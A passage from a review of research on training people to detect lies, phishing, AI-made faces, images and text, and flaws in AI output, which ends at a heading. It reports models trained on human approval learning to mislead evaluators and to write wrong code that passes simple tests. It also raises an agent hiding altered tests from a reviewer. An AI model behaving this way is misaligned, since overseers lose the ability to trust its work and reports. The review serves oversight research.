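Since accuracy rose on lies but hardly changed on truths, the averages suggest a small gain in sensitivity together with a shift towards calling statements lies. The direction of the shift depended on what the course taught. Courses on signs of lying raised accuracy on lies by 0.55 standard deviations and left accuracy on truths unchanged (−0.05). Courses on signs of truthfulness raised accuracy on truths by 0.78 and on lies by 0.25. The following table converts these effects into rough percentages, assuming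 that each person starts from Bond and DePaulo's averages and judges ten lies and ten truths:

| | Lies recognised | Truths recognised | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 47% | 61% | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Course on signs of lying | 56% | 60% | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Course on signs of truthfulness | 51% | 73% | 0.6 | 0.29 |

On these figures, both kinds of course improve sensitivity a little, but the course on signs of lying also makes people more suspicious, while the other makes them more trusting. The course on signs of lying would therefore look better if judged on lies alone, although the other gives the higher d′. The estimates rest on six and four studies respectively, and results for truths varied widely, so the table is more useful for seeing how the effects fit together than for predicting what a particular course would do. Hauch and colleagues could not test for changes in bias directly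 because most studies didn't report the necessary figures. They cite an experiment in which teaching people worthless cues strongly shifted their verdicts towards "lie" or "truth", depending on which the cues were supposed to reveal.

The effect of a course depended on its content, as the lens model predicts. Courses on what people say, such as how much detail they give and whether the story is logically structured, improved accuracy by 0.65 standard deviations. Courses on body language and tone of voice improved it by 0.28, and telling people whether each verdict was right improved it by 0.19. What people say is a more valid cue than how they move, so there is more for a course to teach. But all the courses on signs of truthfulness also used verbal content, so it is hard to say whether the verbal content or the focus on truthfulness made the difference.

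Some of the benefit may come from taking any course, whatever it teaches. Hartwig and Bond cite a study in which people improved slightly whether they learned real cues or fake ones, possibly because any course makes people try harder. Studies that compare a course with no course can't rule this out.

### Cues that trainees could not use

Some courses teach people to spot micro-expressions, very brief facial expressions that supposedly reveal a concealed emotion. Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues (2019), in *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, gave 90 people this training, a bogus course or nothing, then showed each five videos. The trained group did no better than the others, and overall accuracy was slightly below chance. If the groups were equal in size, each made only about 150 judgements, so the experiment counts against a large gain but could have missed one of a few percentage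 points.

A valid cue can also fail if trainees don't recognise it. In *Veracity Judgments Based on Complications*, Deeb, Vrij and colleagues (2024) chose a cue that had done well in earlier research. A complication is anything that makes a situation harder than it needed to be, such as a blocked road or a queue in a shop. Honest people mention complications because they remember them, while liars prefer to keep their stories simple. The researchers taught 38 people the definition and gave them 12 practice transcripts with answers. In a short test, the trainees then found 67 per cent of the complications. Finally, they and 49 untrained people each judged ten new transcripts, half of them false.

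Trainees had a d′ of 0.02 and untrained people −0.01, so neither group could tell truth from lies. The trainees marked far more passages as complications, about 39 each, but roughly 25 of those were not complications, and they found only 29 per cent of the real ones. They still tended to believe that looking for complications had made them more accurate, much like the people who studied the wrong facial features.

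The trainees' marks contained more information than their verdicts. On average, they marked 26 complications in the five true transcripts and 13 in the five false ones. Someone who ignored their verdicts and counted their marks might have done better than chance, although the true transcripts may just have been longer. The course had taught the trainees to look for complications but had not given them a rule for using these to judge a transcript. When the researchers asked what they had relied on, only a fifth named complications, and more than half named the amount of detail.

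Knowing which cues are valid doesn't seem to be enough either. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So!*, asked 246 people whether liars use each of 17 verbal cues more than truth-tellers, less, or equally. They got 5.5 right on average, about what guessing would give. Each person then judged eight statements. People with more accurate beliefs about the cues rated true statements as slightly more credible (a correlation of 0.14), but the accuracy of their beliefs was unrelated to how they rated lies. When people had to choose between "truthful" and "deceptive", the correlation between accurate beliefs and correct judgments was not statistically significant for either kind of statement.

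Those results come from a test on which almost nobody could succeed. Participants recognised 59 per cent of truths and 38 per cent of lies, a d′ just below zero, and on average rated the lies slightly more credible than the truths. If the statements contained hardly any usable cues, knowing more about cues could not have helped. The study also compared people's existing beliefs rather than training anyone, so it can't show what a good course would do.

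### Relying on one good cue

*The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes nine experiments that asked people to judge statements on a single cue, usually how detailed the statement was. This is the opposite approach to courses that teach long lists of signs. The paper mentions a US programme that cost $900 million and trained airport security staff to screen passengers on 92 cues.

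The instructions took a few lines. In two of the experiments, with 338 participants, some people judged directly whether students were telling the truth about what they had been doing on campus. The others rated only how detailed or verifiable each account was, without knowing that some accounts were lies. People who judged truthfulness gave almost the same ratings to lies and truths, while the ratings for detail differed between the two by 1.1 standard deviations. In a later experiment, telling participants they were looking for lies made little difference.

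The choice of cue mattered a lot. When people rated videos for how much the speaker avoided eye contact, lies and truths differed by only 0.21 standard deviations, compared with 1.73 for detail. Adding other valid cues lowered accuracy. In the last two experiments, people who considered only detail were right 59 and 66 per cent of the time, while people who also considered emotion, complications and admitted gaps in memory were right 54 and 59 per cent.

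In the lens model, the likely explanation is that people using four cues were less consistent. They had at least as much information, since detail was among the cues in both conditions, but they had to weigh cues that often conflicted and probably weighed them differently each time. Verschuere and colleagues also cite a study in which people rated statements on 11 cues. The raters correctly scored the true statements as more detailed, but their final verdicts were no better than chance. The trainees who marked complications may have had the same difficulty.

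The most striking result came from live interviews, in which four interviewers rated 44 people's accounts for detail from 0 to 10 and believed anyone who scored 6 or more. They were right about 91 per cent of the truth-tellers and 67 per cent of the liars, for an overall accuracy of 79 per cent. That overall figure is a rough estimate because there were so few interviews and no comparison group, and the cut-off of 6 might not suit other kinds of interview.

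The material also favoured detail as a cue. In one set of transcripts, trained coders found true accounts richer in detail than false ones by 0.96 standard deviations, more than twice the average difference in earlier research. The researchers had told people when to lie, and the truth-tellers were describing recent events they could easily remember. Verschuere and colleagues acknowledge that liars with more at stake might add details to seem credible. Deeb and colleagues likewise object that a liar can defeat a test based on the amount of detail just by talking more.

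An overseer could apply the method by choosing one sign known to accompany a particular flaw and deciding in advance how to respond to it. For example, she might send back every code change that alters a test. The rule would work only while altered tests remained a valid cue, and she would miss every flaw in changes that didn't alter a test.

### Questions that create stronger cues

Because weak cues are the main limit, Hartwig and Bond recommend increasing the differences between liars and truth-tellers rather than teaching people to read the existing ones. Interviewers can do this by making lying harder. Hartwig and Bond describe an experiment in which people had to tell their story in reverse order. This affected liars more than truth-tellers, and observers judged the reversed stories more accurately than ordinary ones.

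Another method uses evidence that the suspect doesn't know about. Hartwig and Bond describe a staged theft in which everyone touched a briefcase but only the liars took a wallet from it. When the interviewer first revealed that the suspect's fingerprints were on the briefcase, guilty and innocent people both gave plausible explanations, such as having moved it while looking for something. When the interviewer withheld this and asked whether they had seen or touched a briefcase, liars often denied having been near it, which contradicted the fingerprint evidence and gave observers something they could use to detect the lie.

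The benefits of harder questioning may be modest. Verschuere and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of methods that add mental effort, ask unexpected questions or encourage people to say more. Average accuracy with these methods was 60 per cent, but only 55 per cent after correcting for publication bias. That estimate doesn't show how well strategic use of evidence works, because contradicting a known fact is a different and potentially much stronger cue than sounding strained.

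A reviewer could try something similar with an AI agent. Before revealing that she has read the record of changes, she could ask the agent whether it changed any tests. She would already know from the record, so the answer would mainly help her decide how far to trust the rest of the agent's report. A truthful answer would be weaker evidence than a false one, since an agent might be honest about the tests and still mislead her about something else.

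### Phishing training on the job

Phishing emails use lies to trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password, and employees have to detect them during ordinary work. Unlike a liar's face, these emails often contain strong cues, such as a link to the wrong website, so the lens model gives more reason to expect training to help.

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested phishing training at UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system. Over eight months, they sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees. Employees who fell for a message received one of several kinds of training, or none if they were in the control group. On average, the trained groups' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. Employees who had recently completed the required annual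 security course did no better than those who had taken it longer ago.

The choice of message affected click rates far more than training did. Fewer than 2 per cent of recipients clicked on a link to update their email password, but about 31 per cent clicked on one supposedly about changes to the holiday policy. As with close non-matches in fingerprints, an organisation could make its training look successful or useless by choosing different test items.

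Most employees spent a minute or less on the training page, so the trial is better evidence about the effect of offering such training than about the effect of absorbing it. People who completed an interactive version were about 19 per cent less likely to fall for later messages, but they had chosen to finish it and may have been more careful to begin with. The trial measured how often people fell for fake messages, not how often they rejected genuine ones, so its results can't distinguish greater sensitivity from greater suspicion. The most useful lesson for anyone planning to train overseers is that even a strong cue doesn't help people who don't stop to check it.

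### Do language models' lies look like human lies?

Psychologists have reason to expect human lies to differ from truths. A person who lived through an event can recall its sights, sounds and places, whereas a liar has to invent them, keep the story straight and worry about getting caught. These reasons don't obviously apply to a language model. A model that reports having tested a program isn't recalling the experience as a witness does, and it can invent details as fluently as it reports real ones.

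Written lies may contain more information than people use. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which software trained to classify statements as true or false averaged 74 per cent accuracy, well above human judges. But a program can exploit patterns found only in the statements it was trained on. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) warns that linguistic cues to deception vary considerably and are not very consistent across domains. Learning the signs of a false hotel review might therefore do little to help an overseer check an agent's report.

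Pfründer and colleagues examined what happens to these cues when a language model does the writing. They trained a classifier to distinguish true personal stories from invented ones, then had people and Llama 3.3 rewrite some of the stories to reverse the classification without changing the meaning. Each had up to ten attempts and saw the classifier's output after every one.

| Aim of the rewriting | Success by people | Success by Llama 3.3 |
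|---|---|---|
| Make a lie look true | 53% | 91% |
| Make a truth look like a lie | 52% | 4% |

People adjusted the cues to suit the task. To make a story look false, for example, they removed the kinds of detail that go with real memories. The model added such detail whichever task it was given. Even when the researchers asked it only to paraphrase, with no mention of deception, the classifier labelled 35 per cent of the rewritten lies as true.

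So a model's style can imitate the signs of an honest human account whether or not the content is true. An overseer who had learned to trust detailed statements might be more willing to believe a model's false ones. The experiment doesn't show that she would, because the judge was a single classifier and humans wrote the original lies. The researchers had also chosen stories that the classifier was very sure about, so any rewriting was likely to lower its confidence. And a model that rewrites someone else's lie on request may write differently from one that misleads a user about its own work.

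Nobody appears to have taught people cues to deception in language models' statements and then tested them on new statements. Measuring how often untrained people accept deceptive answers would not show whether such training could help, because people could do poorly either because the cues are weak or because they use them wrongly. Before designing a course, researchers would need to know whether any cue, in the wording or in the record of what each model did, is reliable across models. If no cue in the wording is, overseers would do better to spend the training time checking the model's claims.

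## Training people to recognise AI-made faces, images and text

Researchers have taught people to recognise AI-made faces, images and text, but not to spot deception in a model's wording. These experiments are the most direct tests so far of training people on AI outputs, partly because the researchers know where every item came from and can easily check participants' answers.

Telling whether AI made something is a different task from telling whether it is wrong. Both AI and people can produce correct or incorrect work, and an overseer usually already knows that she is checking AI output. The two tasks overlap most in pictures, where a hand with six fingers is both a sign of AI and a mistake. In prose, frequent use of the word "crucial" may be a sign of AI but isn't an error.

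In this task, a hit means calling an AI-made item AI-made, and a false alarm means calling a real photograph or human-written text AI-made. A positive c means that people are reluctant to call things AI-made.

### Faces that look more real than photographs

Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, used 80 photographs and 80 faces from StyleGAN3, a generative adversarial network (GAN). One part of the network is trained to produce faces and another to distinguish them from photographs, until the fakes become convincing. Untrained super-recognisers spotted 41 per cent of the fakes, and two groups of people with ordinary ability spotted 31 and 30 per cent.

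The ordinary groups called real faces fake more often than they called fake faces fake, which gives a d′ of about −0.5. A negative d′ means that people can see a difference but mistake which faces are real, so reversing every answer would have given a d′ of about +0.5. One explanation for the mistake is that GAN faces lie close to the average face, and average faces feel familiar.

Other participants first took a lesson of about five minutes. It pointed out faults in six generated faces, such as a single tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, and gave ten practice faces with feedback. The test used different faces. The false-alarm rates in this table are approximate, worked out from the average d′ and c:

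| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-recognisers, untrained | 41% | 37% | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 64% | 36% | 0.74 | −0.02 |
| Ordinary ability, untrained | 31% | 46% | −0.49 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary ability, trained | 51% | 51% | −0.07 | 0.00 |

The trained super-recognisers caught many more fakes without rejecting more real photographs. Training raised the share of fakes caught by people of ordinary ability from 31 to 51 per cent, but they were still guessing, since they also called about half of the real photographs fake. The training had only stopped them from being misled, though a tester who looked only at the fakes they caught would think they had learned to spot them.

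Gray and colleagues also showed new participants a real and a fake face side by side, which removes the effect of any bias towards answering "real" or "fake". Super-recognisers chose correctly 64 per cent of the time with training and 54 per cent without. Ordinary people chose correctly 48 per cent of the time with training and 42 per cent without. So sensitivity improved, but only by about half as much as in the first experiment. The researchers recruited the trained and untrained groups separately instead of assigning people at random. Trained people also took nearly twice as long per face when judging faces one at a time, so some of the gain may have come from looking harder.

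Earlier attempts had mixed results, according to Gray and colleagues' review. Nightingale and Farid raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points with a short lesson and feedback after every face. Bray and colleagues tried three kinds of training. All three trained groups were right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for an untrained group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

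In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (2026), Dawel, George and colleagues argue that teaching people to look for specific faults has been largely ineffective. They instead directed people's attention to their overall impression of a face, without telling them how to use it. According to Scientific American, generators build a face from patterns shared by millions of images, so the result tends to be a little too balanced and conventional. All 45 participants improved on new faces, and average accuracy nearly doubled. A separate group took the test twice without training, which ruled out practice as the explanation.

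The University of Victoria's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud* reports a gain of nearly 30 per cent after less than an hour of training. If both figures describe the same test, and the gain is in percentage points, people started at little more than 30 per cent, well below chance. That is plausible for faces people find hyperrealistic. It would also help explain the large gain, because people who mistake signs of AI faces for signs of real ones can improve a lot just by learning to reverse that judgment.

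### More hits and more false alarms

In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 184 people to a lesson or a coffee break halfway through a detection test. The lesson taught its participants to inspect a face region by region and look for faults such as unnaturally smooth skin or glasses that merge into the face. Half the fake faces came from a GAN and half from a diffusion model, which creates a picture by gradually removing noise.

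Afterwards, the trained group was right 71 per cent of the time and the controls 68 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Trained people caught 79 per cent of fakes, compared with 58 per cent for controls, but they also called more real photographs fake (37 per cent against 22 per cent). These averages give d′ values of about 1.1 for the trained group and 1.0 for the controls, and c values of −0.24 and 0.29. The results suggest that the lesson mainly made people more likely to call any image fake.

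Separating the two kinds of fake changes the picture:

| | GAN faces caught | d′ for GAN faces | Diffusion faces caught | d′ for diffusion faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 63% | 0.7 | 95% | 2.0 |
| Controls | 24% | 0.1 | 93% | 2.2 |

If the trained group had only become readier to call any face fake, by enough to produce the extra false alarms, it would have caught about 40 per cent of the GAN faces. It caught 63 per cent, so people seem to have learned something about GAN faces from the lesson. The lesson did not help with diffusion faces, which untrained people already caught about nine times in ten. Each half of the test contained only four fakes of each kind, so the result could depend on a few unusual pictures.

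A single d′ can mislead when a test mixes easy and hard flaws. A course might help overseers catch the flaws they usually miss and still show no benefit on average, because the extra suspicion causes more false alarms on everything else.

### Intelligence analysts and ordinary pictures

Portraits cropped to the face leave out most of what can go wrong in a picture. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 US government analysts on portraits, full-body shots and groups of people. The analysts made 2,544 judgements, about half before and half after a 30-minute lesson. In the lesson, an expert showed them 50 AI-made pictures and 7 real ones, and explained five kinds of fault, including impossible anatomy, objects that could not work and inconsistent shadows. The real pictures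 contained ordinary defects, such as those left by image compression, so that analysts would not treat every oddity as a sign of AI.

Half the analysts judged set A before the lesson and set B after it, and the others did the reverse. Kamali and colleagues report that accuracy rose by 9 percentage points, mainly because analysts recognised real photographs 14.2 points more often, but these figures measure how much more one group improved than the other. Both groups took the lesson, so its benefit largely cancels out, and the remaining difference is mostly because set A was easier.

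Comparing trained and untrained analysts on the same pictures avoids this problem. On set A, untrained analysts were right 72 per cent of the time and trained ones 78 per cent. On set B, the figures were 68 and 73 per cent. Averaging the two sets gives quite different results from the published ones:

| | Reported gain (points) | Gain on the same pictures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 9 | 5.5 |
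| Real photographs | 14 | 3 |
| AI-made pictures | 4 | 8 |

The paper's signal detection analysis averages over the two orders, and its results fit the smaller gains. Sensitivity rose by 0.36, which chance does not easily explain, while c, a measure of response bias, fell by 0.12, which could easily be chance. So the lesson helped analysts tell AI-made pictures from real ones, and probably did not just make them more suspicious. But most of the improvement came from catching more AI-made pictures, not from trusting more real ones.

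Every analyst took the lesson, so practice on the first 40 pictures could have contributed to the improvement. Analysts with no experience of digital forensics gained 9.2 points, while those with more than a year gained 2.0. Each group had only about ten people, so these figures are imprecise, and regression to the mean may explain part of the inexperienced analysts' gain because they started lowest.

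Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, compared several kinds of lesson with no lesson, in an experiment that recruited 1,200 people. The d′ and c values here come from the average rates:

| | Fakes caught | Real pictures accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 61% | 84% | 1.3 | 0.35 |
| Written tips | 69% | 83% | 1.4 | 0.23 |
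| The same tips with example pictures | 74% | 80% | 1.5 | 0.09 |
| Game of finding the fault | 66% | 81% | 1.3 | 0.24 |
| Ten pictures with feedback | 60% | 84% | 1.3 | 0.38 |
| Explanation of how generators work | 64% | 84% | 1.4 | 0.31 |

Example pictures helped most. Of the 13-percentage-point rise in the share of fakes caught, about 6 points would have come from the change in criterion (how readily people call a picture fake) alone. Geissler and colleagues conclude that none of the lessons made people more sceptical of real pictures, but the margin of error for the illustrated tips includes a fall of up to 9 points in the share of real pictures accepted as real.

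### Text: feedback and exposure

Untrained readers are bad at recognising AI-written text. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgements of news texts and could not distinguish the work of any of six language models from human writing.

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, tested whether feedback helps people recognise AI-generated text. They gave GPT-4o the first part of a Czech text and asked it to continue in the same style. Then they showed 254 native speakers about 100 words each from the model's continuation and the original, side by side, and asked which a person had written. Each participant judged 17 pairs. Half the participants learned the answer after every pair, and the rest saw only their overall result at the end.

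People who received feedback were right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for people who did not. Participants had to choose one text from each pair, so being more suspicious of every text cannot explain the difference. The odds of a correct answer rose by about 5 per cent with each trial for people who received feedback, and so more than doubled over the session, while the others' accuracy did not improve.

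Participants found the AI text easier to read in about 70 per cent of pairs, but at first they tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one. Feedback weakened this mistaken assumption and made their confidence a better guide to their accuracy. People who received feedback were most accurate when they were most certain, whereas those who did not were least accurate when most certain, and were then wrong more than half the time. Average confidence was about the same in both groups.

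Ten rounds of feedback had no effect in Geissler and colleagues' experiment with pictures. Milička and colleagues used text, gave more rounds of feedback, and showed the two texts side by side with their sources labelled, which made it easier to see what distinguished them. Any of these differences could explain why the results differed.

How often people used AI did not predict their accuracy in the Czech study. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) seem to contradict this in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*. They paid nine people, who received no training or feedback, to judge whether English articles of up to 1,000 words were written by AI and to explain their verdicts. On the first 60 articles, the five people who often used chatbots for writing or editing caught 93 per cent of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of the human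 ones. The other four, who never used chatbots or used them only for other tasks, caught 57 per cent and wrongly flagged about 52 per cent. These rates give a d′ of about 3.2 for the frequent users and 0.1 for the others.

The frequent users knew which words and sentence patterns chatbots overuse. The others suspected any unusual word or neutral tone, and some wrongly thought that correct grammar pointed to a human author. General use may not have helped in the Czech study because asking a chatbot for a recipe, unlike editing its prose every day, does not require attention to its wording. The longer articles also contained more evidence than 100-word extracts.

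The comparison doesn't prove that exposure created the skill, because people who are sensitive to style may be more likely to work as editors. Russell and colleagues began with one excellent annotator and recruited four more with similar backgrounds, all of whom did well. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the results could reflect talent rather than practice. Milička and colleagues' random assignment provides better evidence that people can learn the skill, although their trained readers did far worse than Russell and colleagues' experts.

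### When the generator changes

A fault that reveals one generator's output as fake may be absent from the next generator's output. Suppose a course teaches people to call a picture fake if a hand looks malformed. If hands look malformed in 60 per cent of a generator's pictures and 5 per cent of photographs, the rule gives a d′ of 1.9. If the next generator malforms hands in only 5 per cent of its pictures, the hit rate falls to 5 per cent and d′ falls to zero. The false-alarm rate stays the same, so trainees cannot tell that the rule has stopped working unless they are tested.

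Training had similar results with morphed passport photographs, which blend the faces of different people. Gray and colleagues describe one study in which training improved detection when the morphs had blurred hair and jawlines. In another, the researchers removed such obvious faults and taught people to look for subtler ones, such as smooth skin, but the training had no effect. Rehman and colleagues expect that trainers will have to revise their lists of faults for future generators. They add that developers could use this kind of training to improve the generators.

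None of these training experiments taught people on one generator and tested them on a later one. The closest substitute is Russell and colleagues' retest of their five experts, who had learned from exposure, not a course. The researchers first switched to articles by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then to o1-pro, a reasoning model that OpenAI released during the study. In the final round, they also instructed o1-pro to write more like a human.

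| Source of the AI articles | Average hits | Hits of the weakest expert |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 80% |
| o1-pro | 79% | 17% |
| o1-pro, told to sound human | 74% | 0% |

Almost all of the decline with o1-pro came from one person, who had caught at least 87 per cent of articles by the earlier models. This expert had come to treat informality as a sign of a human author, and o1-pro could write informally. The other four still caught at least 87 per cent of o1-pro's articles in both rounds, and a majority vote of all five missed only one of 60. An average score or a majority verdict can therefore hide that one reviewer's method has stopped working.

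This is encouraging evidence of transfer, but it comes from five people, and the models are now about two years old. The experts also had a variety of signs to fall back on, and someone who has learned five faults from a slide deck may have fewer.

Faces from newer generators are not always harder to detect. Gray and colleagues think that StyleGAN3 made their test harder than earlier ones with StyleGAN2, but Kamali and colleagues report that in an experiment by Chen and others, the StyleGAN3 faces had more obvious faults. The type of generator doesn't reliably predict difficulty either. Rehman and colleagues' untrained participants caught about 90 per cent of faces from a diffusion model. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 110 untrained people on faces made with ChatGPT, which also used a diffusion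 model. These participants caught only about 20 per cent of the fakes. The researchers had matched each fake to a photograph and adjusted its colour, brightness and blur. A course that works on one set of diffusion images may therefore fail on another.

Dawel and colleagues suggest that overall impressions may remain useful cues for longer than individual faults, because they reflect how generators work. This is reasonable, but a developer could train a generator to make more distinctive faces. So far the team has shown only that its method works on StyleGAN faces. The University of Aberdeen's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* quotes Dawel as saying the researchers still need to find out whether the method generalises to other AI-made faces.

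### When weeks pass

Most of these experiments tested people straight after the lesson, so they cannot show whether the benefit lasts. Geissler and colleagues invited everyone back after two weeks to judge new pictures, and 764 returned. Those who had seen the illustrated tips caught 68 per cent of fakes, compared with 64 per cent among those who had no lesson, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Calculated from the averages, d′ was about 1.3 for both groups. With about 130 people in each group, the study could have missed a small lasting benefit.

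A 2024 preprint by Seabrooke and two colleagues reported a more hopeful result. According to Gray and colleagues, its training had a large effect on the detection of AI-made faces, and the effect lasted at least 20 days. The two results may differ because of the training or the pictures, so it isn't clear how often people would need a refresher.

A refresher would help people who have forgotten what to look for, but not people who remember faults that the latest model no longer makes. An employer can tell which problem it has by testing trained staff on outputs from the old and new models. If staff do badly only on the new model's outputs, the course needs new examples.

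## Flaws that have to be worked out

Many flaws in AI outputs have no telltale sign that a reader could learn to spot, unlike a sixth finger in an image or a word that chatbots overuse. A wrong step in a proof, a program or a treatment plan can look just like a right one, and a reader can find it only by redoing the reasoning or checking a source.

Suppose someone asks a model for a function that returns the highest temperature in a list, and gets this:

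```
def highest(temperatures):
    best = 0
    for t in temperatures:
        if t > best:
            best = t
    return best
```

A function meant to find the highest temperature in a list starts with a best value of 0 and replaces it whenever a reading is higher. It correctly returns 8 for 3, 8 and 5, but for −4, −2 and −9 it returns 0 instead of −2, because no reading is higher than the starting value. To find the flaw, a reviewer has to ask what happens when every reading is below zero and then trace the code.

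An experienced programmer may have met this bug before and notice the starting value at once, so whether a reviewer can recognise a flaw or has to work it out depends partly on the reviewer. The code's purpose determines whether there is a flaw at all. The same function would work if the list held people's ages.

### What survives of the fingerprint analogy

A tester can measure code reviewers the same way as fingerprint examiners, by scoring them against ground truth and separating their sensitivity from their response bias. The tester can also expect the choice of items to matter as much as it does with fingerprints.

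The account of how people become skilled carries over less well. A fingerprint examiner has all her evidence in the two prints in front of her, but a code reviewer also has to think up cases the code might get wrong, and a doctor also has to consult the patient's record or the current guidelines. Practice on thousands of functions would help a reviewer recognise bugs she has met before, but she would still have to work out the others.

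Working out flaws also strains memory. According to *Does Order Matter?* (2026), a study of code review, building a mental model of a program and reasoning about bugs spread across it are among the demands that often exceed working memory. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) reports that reviewers with more working memory tend to find more of these scattered bugs, which is a reason to select reviewers for working memory as well as train them.

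When two fingerprint examiners disagree about a print, neither can easily prove the other wrong, but a code reviewer who suspects the temperature function can run it on −4, −2 and −9 and show that it returns 0. An organisation can therefore have several people review the same code and act on any flaw that one of them demonstrates, with fewer false alarms than the same rule would cause for prints or X-rays.

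### How often reviewers miss them

Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four drafts contained an error, and the researchers checked whether each physician's edits removed it. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts on average and that only one fixed all four.

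Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors: a misspelt drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug. Readers could spot the misspelling from the text alone, but catching the last two errors required clinical reasoning. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and 35 to 45 per cent sent the flawed drafts unedited. Primary care physicians learn the signs of ketoacidosis, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation. Many probably read the drafts without working through the cases, whether from haste or trust in the tool. Four errors are too few to show which kinds are hardest to catch.

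Less experienced readers also struggle. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) cites a study in which medical trainees detected AI hallucinations (invented or false statements) with 55 per cent accuracy overall and 44 per cent in complex cases.

A small pilot in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of checking more directly. Each of 21 people judged three AI recommendations for everyday decisions, such as which earbuds to buy. One recommendation was sound, one broke a requirement stated in the brief, and one contradicted its source. Six people noticed the broken requirement, which they could find by checking the brief. Only one noticed the contradiction, which required checking the source. The researchers then left factual errors out of their main experiment because so few people caught them. That was sensible for their study, but if other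 researchers do the same, published miss rates will understate how often people miss the hardest flaws.

Professional programmers do somewhat better on short programs. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 flaws in 12 programs and recruited 29 developers, who averaged 11 years of programming experience. Reviewers without AI help found a median of half the flaws, although they could run the programs and their tests. Most of the flaws made the code harder to maintain rather than making it give wrong answers, so the result doesn't measure how often reviewers miss bugs alone. As with fingerprint examiners, years of experience did not predict who found a flaw.

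People can be much better at removing visible errors. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. This may be because a misheard word often makes its sentence nonsensical. The review warns that omissions may be harder to spot because the reader has to notice what is missing. However, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors.

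### When training rewards looking right

Surface plausibility is the fluency, structure and apparent evidence that make an answer look right whether or not it is. Training a model on human approval, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can increase it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge models' outputs from before and after this training. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage, and ten students of computing or electronics had ten minutes to judge each program. To compare fairly how often people missed wrong answers before and after training, the researchers used only questions that the model got wrong both times.

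| Task and source of the reward | Misses, before and after | All errors, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, ratings of similar answers | 41% → 65% | 43% → 59% |
| Passage questions, general chatbot preferences | 47% → 70% | 41% → 48% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 30% → 48% | 31% → 46% |

After training, the models were barely better at the tasks, but people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their outputs. Depending on the task and reward, 71 to 90 per cent of evaluators made more errors once the models had been trained, so replacing a few weak evaluators would not have solved the problem.

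On the passage questions, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. On the programming task, wrong programs became more tangled, and evaluators who could not follow the logic relied on running tests. Before the training, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but afterwards some passed every test the evaluators tried.

The programming reward helps explain this. The researchers lacked enough human ratings of code, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. They chose this reward because they had seen evaluators write two or three simple tests per program. The model learned to satisfy the checks people usually make. When the researchers rewarded correct outputs instead, the model misled people far less often, which suggests that the imperfect reward caused the problem.

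The models were small and are now several generations old. Few people can read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words, in the three minutes allowed, so evaluators had to take much of the quoted evidence on trust. With more time, they might have missed fewer wrong answers.

Later evidence is less direct. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people rate several chatbots over three rounds and found that evaluators relied more on form and fluency as the tasks became denser. The study is largely interpretive, so it is better evidence of how such mistakes arise than of how common they are. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) examines AI-written code that passed a project's tests but was still wrong, finding the faults by comparing the code with human versions and tracing it using inputs that triggered the bugs.

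Field data are less worrying. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examined a company that had ordered a doubling of output. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix within a week of an AI-labelled code change than after other changes, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. They seem to have been busier in general, with little sign of extra repair work. The comparison covers two weeks at most, so it would miss bugs that surface later.

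### What reviewers can learn

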